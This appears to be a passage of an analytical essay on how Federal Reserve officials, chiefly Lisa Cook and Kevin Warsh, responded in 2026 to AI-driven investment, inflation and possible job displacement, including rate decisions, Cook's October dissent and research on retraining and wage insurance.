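The Fed's strategy allows officials to reach either conclusion. The Federal Reserve's *2025 Statement on Longer-Run Goals and Monetary Policy Strategy* (2025) says that estimates of maximum employment are "necessarily uncertain and subject to revision", so the FOMC can decide that AI has lowered maximum employment. It also says that employment can at times exceed those estimates without necessarily endangering price stability. An official who thought the natural rate of unemployment had risen to 5.3 percent could therefore still let unemployment fall below that rate while watching inflation.

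The statement replaced a 2020 version under which the FOMC was to respond to "shortfalls" of employment from its maximum. As the ABA Banking Journal (2025) notes, the FOMC dropped that word from the new version and promised to "act forcefully" to keep inflation expectations at 2 percent. It reaffirmed the statement unanimously four weeks before Cook's Washington speech.

The statement promises a "balanced approach" when the two goals conflict, but it sets no numerical weights. This approach is not the balanced-approach rule, despite the shared name.

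Cook's scenario puts the Fed's two goals in conflict only if some of the new unemployment is slack. If half of it is slack and inflation is 3 percent, both goals are off target and the FOMC has to balance them. If all of it is structural, employment is already at its maximum by the statement's definition, and only inflation is off target. Under the statement, the Fed would then have little reason to cut rates, however much hardship the unemployment caused, and help for the unemployed would have to come from elsewhere.

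### Retraining and wage insurance

Cook thought that education and workforce policy might suit the problem better than interest rates. Some of the best training programs prepare people for jobs in a particular industry and help them find one. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), by Lawrence Katz and colleagues, reviewed randomized trials of such programs and found that they raised participants' earnings by roughly 10 to 40 percent. At about $6,000 a person, training the 1.7 million people who might be displaced each year in Cook's scenario would cost around $10 billion a year. But these programs screened their applicants and mostly served low-wage workers, so they may do less for an experienced coder who has lost a high-paying job.

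Trade Adjustment Assistance is a federal program for people who lost jobs to foreign competition. In *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018), Benjamin Hyman compared similar applicants whose cases went to more and less lenient investigators. Those who got help gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained, but were about $50,000 ahead after ten years. By then, their annual earnings were no longer higher than the other workers', which suggests that new skills can also go out of date. That could happen sooner if AI keeps taking over more tasks.

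Wage insurance pays people part of the difference when they take a lower-paid job. The same federal program offered workers aged 50 or older half of their lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared people on either side of the age limit and found that eligible workers were roughly 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job in the first two years. A randomized trial in Canada in the 1990s found a much smaller effect, about 4 points. The American program also excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000, so it would need a higher limit to help many displaced professionals.

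Neither kind of program necessarily creates more jobs. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (2013), Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested job-search help for young, educated unemployed people in France. Those who received help found stable jobs sooner, but partly at the expense of those who didn't, especially where the job market was weak. So if some of the unemployment in an AI boom is slack, retraining should work better alongside rate cuts. This fits Cook's view that monetary policy would still have a role.

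## What Cook and the Fed did during 2026

Unemployment fell from 4.4 percent in December 2025 to 4.0 percent in November 2026, so the Fed did not have to decide whether an AI-driven rise was a sign of slack. Inflation rose, partly because of spending on AI. In February, Cook had doubted that rate cuts could help displaced workers. By October she was voting to raise rates, while most of her colleagues preferred to wait.

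The Fed cut its main rate by a quarter point three times in late 2025. In *The Economic Outlook and Monetary Policy*, Cook (2025) explained that she supported the October cut because the risks to employment seemed greater than the risks to inflation. By February 2026, the case for more cuts had weakened. Core inflation was about 3 percent at the end of 2025, according to American Banker's *Fed's Cook calls recent inflation numbers 'disappointing'*. Jerome Powell, then Fed chairman, had said in December that inflation would be in the low 2 percent range without tariffs. A tariff should raise prices only once, so he had reason to expect inflation to fall back without higher rates.

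Inflation had risen further by 27 May, when Cook said in a speech at Stanford that PCE inflation was 3.8 percent over the year to April and core inflation was 3.3 percent, the highest since 2023. She attributed the overall increase mainly to gasoline, which the conflict in Iran had made more expensive. Like tariffs, an oil shock should raise inflation only temporarily. But she worried that firms would build the higher costs into their prices and workers into their wage demands, and that demand from AI investment would add another shock.

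She was less worried about jobs. Unemployment had been 4.3 percent in April, about the same as the previous summer and in line with estimates of the natural rate, so she judged that labor supply and demand were roughly in balance. She expected inflation to fall without a rate increase and the labor market to stay stable without a cut. She was ready to raise rates if inflation did not start falling soon enough. She was also "prepared to adjust my policy stance downward should the labor market deteriorate".

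### Whether the promise to cut fits her February argument

The promise fits Cook's February argument if she meant a deterioration caused by weak demand. In May she gave two reasons to worry about jobs. The Middle East conflict could reduce demand or make firms hesitate to hire, which would create slack, and AI might destroy jobs before it created new ones. She promised only to be "highly attentive" to the AI risk. Cutting rates in response to slack from the conflict, but holding them if AI destroyed jobs, would follow her February argument.

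But Cook did not attach that condition to her promise. In the worked example, where unemployment rises from 4.3 to 5.3 percent while output grows by 3 percent, most people would say that the labor market had deteriorated. Read literally, her May speech means she would then cut interest rates, even though her February argument implies that a cut might mostly raise prices.

Cook also did not explain how she would tell whether a rise in unemployment came from an AI productivity boom or a weak economy. In May she judged the labor market by comparing unemployment with existing estimates of the natural rate, which move too slowly to reflect a sudden effect of AI.

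Cook might also cut rates even if some of the unemployment were structural. In February she described a trade-off, and a policymaker facing one can accept a little more inflation in return for more jobs. That choice is easier with inflation at 2 percent than at 3.8 percent, so her promise to cut probably offered displaced workers less in May than it would have in a year of stable prices.

### The summer and Warsh's questions

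In a 15 July speech to the Exchequer Club in Washington, Cook called persistently high inflation an "unacceptable burden" on families. But two weeks later she voted to keep the federal funds rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent, while three FOMC members voted to raise it. She wanted to see whether pressure from tariffs, the war and AI investment would ease, according to The Standard's *Feds Cook ready to raise rates if inflation doesnt start easing*.

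Warsh described the same combination at Jackson Hole on 28 August. Unemployment was 4.1 percent and claims for benefits were near their lowest level in decades, which he considered consistent with full employment. PCE inflation was 3.7 percent over twelve months and an annualized 4.1 percent over the last six. To measure how widely inflation had spread, he calculated that 54 percent of the 199 kinds of goods and services in the index had risen in price by more than 3 percent in a year. That share was down from about 77 percent at the height of the post-pandemic inflation, but well above the 32 percent of the two decades before the pandemic.

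Business investment in equipment and in intangibles such as software had grown by around 9 percent over the year, and Warsh attributed more than half of the growth in capital spending in 2026 to AI. Banks were also lending on fairly easy terms, and companies could borrow at interest rates only slightly higher than the government's. Warsh thought it would be hard to describe financial conditions as restrictive, except in a few sectors such as housing and agriculture.

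Besides asking whether AI would raise productivity and replace workers, he asked whether the next generation of models would need even more capital or would help engineers find a cheaper way to build them. The answer affects how long the construction boom will keep pushing up prices. He also asked who would receive the gains, which may go first to AI laboratories, chipmakers, energy producers and cloud providers, and only later to other businesses and consumers. If the gains stayed concentrated, weak spending could turn some of the displaced workers' unemployment into slack.

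In setting out his principles, Warsh said he did not believe the Fed's two goals work at cross-purposes, at least over the medium term. Cook had described a case in which they would. Both could be right if displaced workers found new jobs within a few years, but the FOMC would still have to choose an interest rate in the meantime.

### The September increase and the cost of building data centers

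In September the FOMC voted unanimously to raise its target range for the federal funds rate by a quarter of a point, to 3.75–4 percent. It was the first increase in three years, according to 杨 (2026), in *美联储理事库克为10月异见投票辩护* ("Fed Governor Cook Defends Her October Dissent").

Cook gave her fullest account of AI and prices on 28 September. Irwin (2026), in *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term*, quotes her as expecting productivity gains to bring "modest disinflation within the next few years", but not in time to offset the inflationary pressure that was spreading that autumn. She thought AI was delaying inflation's return to 2 percent for now. She still saw only limited evidence that it was widely disrupting the labor market. In February she had said that AI's effect might take five to ten years to appear in productivity statistics. The September forecast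 was more hopeful about timing, but the two views are compatible because firms' costs can fall before economists can confirm a new trend.

Data centers raise prices because they need things that suppliers cannot quickly produce more of. If a memory chip factory is running at full capacity and a cloud company offers more for its chips than phone makers do, phone makers bid up the price of the remaining chips, and shoppers pay more for phones. Electricians are also scarce, so when a contractor building a data center offers them higher pay, a homebuilder has to match it or wait, and houses become more expensive. Data centers also compete with households and other businesses for electricity and copper.

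Some of these effects were already visible in May, when Cook cited large price increases for chips, other high-tech equipment and software, and faster wage growth in specialized construction trades. Electricity and water prices had each risen about 5 percent in a year. In October, smartphone prices rose at the fastest pace on record, according to *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026).

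Cook distinguished price increases that stay within AI-related industries from those that spread. Irwin reports that in September she attributed part of the jump in chip, computer and software prices to buyers shifting their spending toward AI, and expected it to fade once producers expanded. She said that using monetary policy against inflation in a single sector "could be a mistake" because interest rates are too blunt to aim at one industry. She was more concerned about rising costs for construction, labor and energy, which the whole economy uses.

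Suppose that phones, computers and software make up 4 percent of consumer spending and their prices rise by 10 percent. That adds 0.4 points to inflation for a year. In the second year, these prices add nothing to inflation if they stay at the new level, and lower it if they fall. But if all other prices start rising by 3 percent a year instead of 2, inflation is nearly a full point higher, and it stays higher until spending weakens or firms change their pricing. The Fed's tools are meant for this second problem. Raising rates to deal with the first would slow the whole economy over something that would probably pass.

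This distinction is harder to make with real data. Restaurant meals may cost more because of higher electricity bills, tariffs on food or a shortage of workers. Direct effects can also be small. Electricity accounts for only 1 or 2 percent of consumer spending, so a 5 percent increase in its price adds less than a tenth of a point to inflation. Core inflation, which excludes food and energy, was 3.3 percent in April and about 3.2 percent at the time of the September meeting, so it had not clearly risen over the summer, although AI investment kept growing.

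Two days after the AI speech, Cook told a conference on rural investment that inflation had been "too high for too long", and that she wanted to bring it down while keeping the labor market strong. Saphir (2026), in *Fed's Cook*, reports that Williams, by contrast, saw "no urgency" about another rate increase, and that inflation in August had risen less than forecasters expected. It was 3.4 percent over the year, below Warsh's September estimate of about 3.6 percent.

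On 1 October, Cook joined Williams for a discussion at the New York Fed. Saphir reports that she named the AI build-out as one of her main concerns for 2027, because the inflation it caused might not go away quickly and she did not know where the next shortages would appear. She also questioned the standard central banking practice of "looking through" supply shocks. The Fed has usually left rates alone when, for example, a war raises the price of oil, because higher rates reduce employment and cannot produce more oil. But supply shocks now come more often and their effects have lasted surprisingly long, so Cook thought the best response might differ depending on which sectors were affected.

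This step was interesting because Cook had argued in February that interest rates are poorly suited to unemployment that does not come from weak spending. The traditional view applies the same reasoning to both sides of the Fed's mandate, so the Fed should not cut rates to cure structural unemployment or raise them to cure an oil shortage. Cook kept the first rule but relaxed the second, and both positions favor higher rates. She treated inflation differently because it had been above target for more than five years, and a long series of temporary shocks can change people's expectations of inflation. AI construction is also a form of spending that higher rates can in principle restrain, so it is not purely a supply shock.

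### Cook's October dissent

On 28 October the FOMC left rates unchanged, and Cook was one of two members who voted against the decision (Irwin, 2026, *Fed leaves rates steady as governor Lisa Cook dissents*). She and Beth Hammack, the president of the Cleveland Fed, wanted another quarter-point increase. It was Cook's first dissent on monetary policy in four years at the Fed. According to 杨, the minutes show that members who favored waiting saw value in getting more data first.

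Hammack favored raising rates gradually and worried that businesses had become more willing to pass higher costs on to customers, according to EconoTimes' *Hammack Favors Gradual Fed Hikes, Cites Firms’ Growing Willingness to Raise Prices* (2026). If she is right, a shortage of chips or electricians now raises inflation more than it would have when firms preferred to absorb part of the cost.

Cook explained her vote in a speech on 20 November at the Central Bank of Chile's annual conference in Santiago. Inflation had been above 2 percent for 67 months in a row and had spread to air fares, appliances, furniture, hotels and restaurants, according to 证券时报's *美联储加息，又传新消息* (2026) ("More News on Fed Rate Increases"). She saw no clear sign that it would soon fall. Rates were too low to restrain AI investment, and high share prices were supporting consumer spending. If the Fed raised rates too slowly,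 it might later have to raise them further and faster, which would strain the financial system and hurt households. She said that one increase was not enough and that the Fed had no room to be patient.

Announced plans for data centers had passed $2 trillion, up from $1.5 trillion in May, and companies had carried out only a small part of them. Spread evenly over five years, $2 trillion would be $400 billion a year, or about 1.3 percent of GDP. Some of that would go to foreign chipmakers, and companies may cancel some of the projects. But even half of it would add a lot to demand in an economy already near full employment.

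Cook's point that rates were not restraining AI investment is plausible, but it also exposes a weakness in her remedy. If rates rise by a quarter of a point, a company that borrows $1 billion for a data center pays an extra $2.5 million a year. If it expects the data center to earn $150 million a year, it will still build it. A family taking out a $400,000 mortgage would pay about $1,000 more in the first year, and may decide not to buy. Higher rates would therefore reduce AI-related inflation largely by cutting other spending. For example, less housebuilding would free electricians to work on data centers. Housing was one of the few sectors that Warsh had already described as strained.

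Her vote also depended on the claim that inflation had spread, because in September she had said that using interest rates against inflation in a single sector might be a mistake. The list of categories in the Santiago speech supports that claim. The list is weaker evidence that AI caused the inflation, since expensive fuel raises air fares and tariffs raise the price of furniture. The cause matters less for the interest rate, because the Fed has to respond to general inflation whatever started it.

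In Santiago, Cook repeated much of her February account of the labor market. She said that jobs might disappear before new ones were created, that demand for coders and simultaneous interpreters had cooled, and that young people were taking longer to find work. In her view, history made permanent mass unemployment unlikely, and AI had not yet had a marked effect on the overall unemployment rate. Her vote did not depend on this account, because unemployment was close to the natural rate and inflation was well above target. An official who rejected her argument about slack could have voted the same way.

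### Warsh's three scenarios

Warsh had come closer to Cook's argument four days earlier, when he opened a Fed conference on productivity and jobs in San Francisco. He described three ways AI might affect the economy, calling them "illustrative scenarios, not forecasts", according to Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026). He referred to AI as "super intelligence", the name President Trump has ordered federal agencies to use.

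| Scenario | Growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's benefits spread widely | Persistently above its long-run average | Close to full employment |
| AI displaces many workers | Above its long-run average | Higher than full employment would imply |
| AI disappoints investors | Slows, then recovers without the productivity gains | Rises more noticeably |

The second scenario has the same strong growth and rising unemployment as Cook's, but it may differ on slack. In Inquisitr's paraphrase, automation and labor market frictions could push unemployment above the level consistent with full employment. Taken literally, that excess is slack and a reason to cut rates, whereas Cook's argument requires AI to raise the full-employment level. But economists usually treat frictions, such as retraining time, as a reason for a higher natural rate. Warsh may therefore have had the same idea as Cook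 but measured unemployment against the old natural rate.

His third scenario, in which share prices fall and companies stop building, would require a different response. The unemployment would be slack, as in Barr's scenario of a stall, and the pressure on chip and electricity prices would ease, so the Fed could cut rates with little risk. This scenario seemed plausible on the day he spoke, because technology shares were falling in the latest of several sell-offs.

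The Fed's staff have begun to use simplified models to study such cases. Rugaber reports that Warsh did not discuss interest rates or mention inflation in the speech, although he had long argued that AI would lower inflation. Warsh said that productivity growth had been reasonably strong but "hasn't yet broken out definitively and structurally to the upside". Three days earlier, Jefferson had pointed out that even if AI permanently raised productivity growth, interest rates could go up because firms would want to borrow more to invest.

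Warsh's approach makes it hard to predict how he would respond to the second scenario. He objects to forward guidance, the practice of telling the public where rates are likely to go, and argued that guidance in 2021 may have slowed the Fed's response to inflation. At Jackson Hole he also declined to say how he would react to particular data, because he thinks economists do not understand the economy well enough to follow a fixed rule. Cook was more specific in her May speech, naming one development that would lead her to raise rates and one that would lead her to cut them.

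The disagreement mattered in October, when, 证券时报 reports, some officials who favored a rate increase were willing to accept a pause if the Fed made clear that more increases would follow. Warsh's policy was to avoid that kind of signal. Market analyst Ed Yardeni said Warsh's refusal to give guidance might limit the Fed's flexibility when it needed it most.

### The task force on productivity and jobs

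The San Francisco conference was part of the work of the task force on productivity and jobs, one of five that Warsh set up soon after he became chairman. Its three leaders, according to ABC News' *Andreessen, Chetty among leaders of Fed's new task forces evaluating operations* (2026), are Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI companies; Asha Sharma, an executive at Microsoft; and Charles Jones, a Stanford economist on leave at Anthropic. Warsh asked all five groups for recommendations by the end of 2026, though he has warned that some may be late. He said in August that their advice would not affect current interest-rate decisions.

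Andreessen told the conference that AI's economic effects would disappoint both utopians and doomers, according to *How tech leaders could shape the Fed's thinking on AI* (Brown, 2026). He divided the economy into industries that change quickly, such as technology and media, and ones that change slowly, such as health care, education and housing. He said regulation and weak competition hold back technology in the slower industries, which could limit both job losses and productivity gains.

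Arithmetic supports part of Andreessen's argument. If the fast-changing industries produce 20 percent of output and their productivity grows by 10 percent a year, while productivity in the rest of the economy grows by 1 percent, overall productivity grows by 2.8 percent. That is below the 3.5 percent in the worked example. If Andreessen is right, Cook's scenario is unlikely, because the productivity boom would be too small. But displaced workers might look for jobs in the slow industries he describes. If licensing rules keep a former coder from becoming a nurse or teacher, the barriers that limit job losses could also keep people who do lose their jobs unemployed for longer.

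Several executives described large gains. Max Levchin, who runs the lending company Affirm, said AI had made its engineers five times as productive and reduced the cost of developing a feature by 80 percent. Patrick Collison of the payments company Stripe said twice as many new businesses were starting on its platform each week as a year earlier. New firms are an important source of jobs, but Brown notes that start-ups are more willing to let AI work independently, so they may grow with fewer employees.

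Erik Wexler, the head of the hospital system Providence, gave an example from one of Andreessen's slow industries. Software that transcribes appointments was saving some doctors two to four hours of paperwork a day. That shows up as productivity growth if the doctors use the time to see more patients, because the hospital then produces more care with the same staff. If they just stop doing paperwork in the evenings, they are better off, but the hospital treats no more people than before.

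These executives can see productivity gains inside their own companies long before the gains appear in national statistics. They are less able to see what happens to the people they no longer hire, which is the part of Cook's argument with the least evidence. Another of the five groups, which is reviewing the Fed's data sources, may be as useful here. Its leaders include Raj Chetty, a Harvard economist known for using very large data sets to follow families' incomes over decades. Similar records could show whether young people who miss out on office jobs find other work, go back to college or stay unemployed.

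### The December decision

After the September increase, the Fed's rate was still lower relative to inflation than at the start of the year. The last column of the table shows a rough inflation-adjusted rate, which is the middle of the Fed's range minus PCE inflation.

| As of | PCE inflation, latest 12 months | Unemployment | Fed's range | Adjusted for inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 2.9% | 4.4% | 3.5–3.75% | 0.7% |
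| Late May | 3.8% | 4.3% | 3.5–3.75% | −0.2% |
| Late August | 3.7% | 4.1% | 3.5–3.75% | −0.1% |
| Early October | 3.4% | 4.1% | 3.75–4% | 0.5% |

On this measure, rates were below the FOMC's 1.1 percent estimate of the neutral rate all year, which supports Cook's view that they were not restraining the economy. But borrowers care about future inflation more than past inflation. If they expected prices to rise by 2.5 percent a year, the inflation-adjusted rate in October was about 1.4 percent, slightly above neutral. Warsh said in August that medium-term expectations were stable, so the past-inflation figures probably make policy look looser than it was.

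Inflation picked up again in October, and many FOMC members then signaled support for another rate increase. 杨 reports that by late November traders considered one almost certain at the meeting that ends on 9 December. Waller had made a case for a single half-point increase, but traders thought quarter-point increases in December and January were more likely. In the last jobs report before the meeting, published on 4 December, payrolls fell slightly but unemployment dropped to 4.0 percent. A quarter-point increase would raise the Fed's target range to 4 to 4.25 percent. At August's inflation rate of 3.4 percent, that would return the inflation-adjusted rate to about 0.7 percent, its level when Cook spoke in February.
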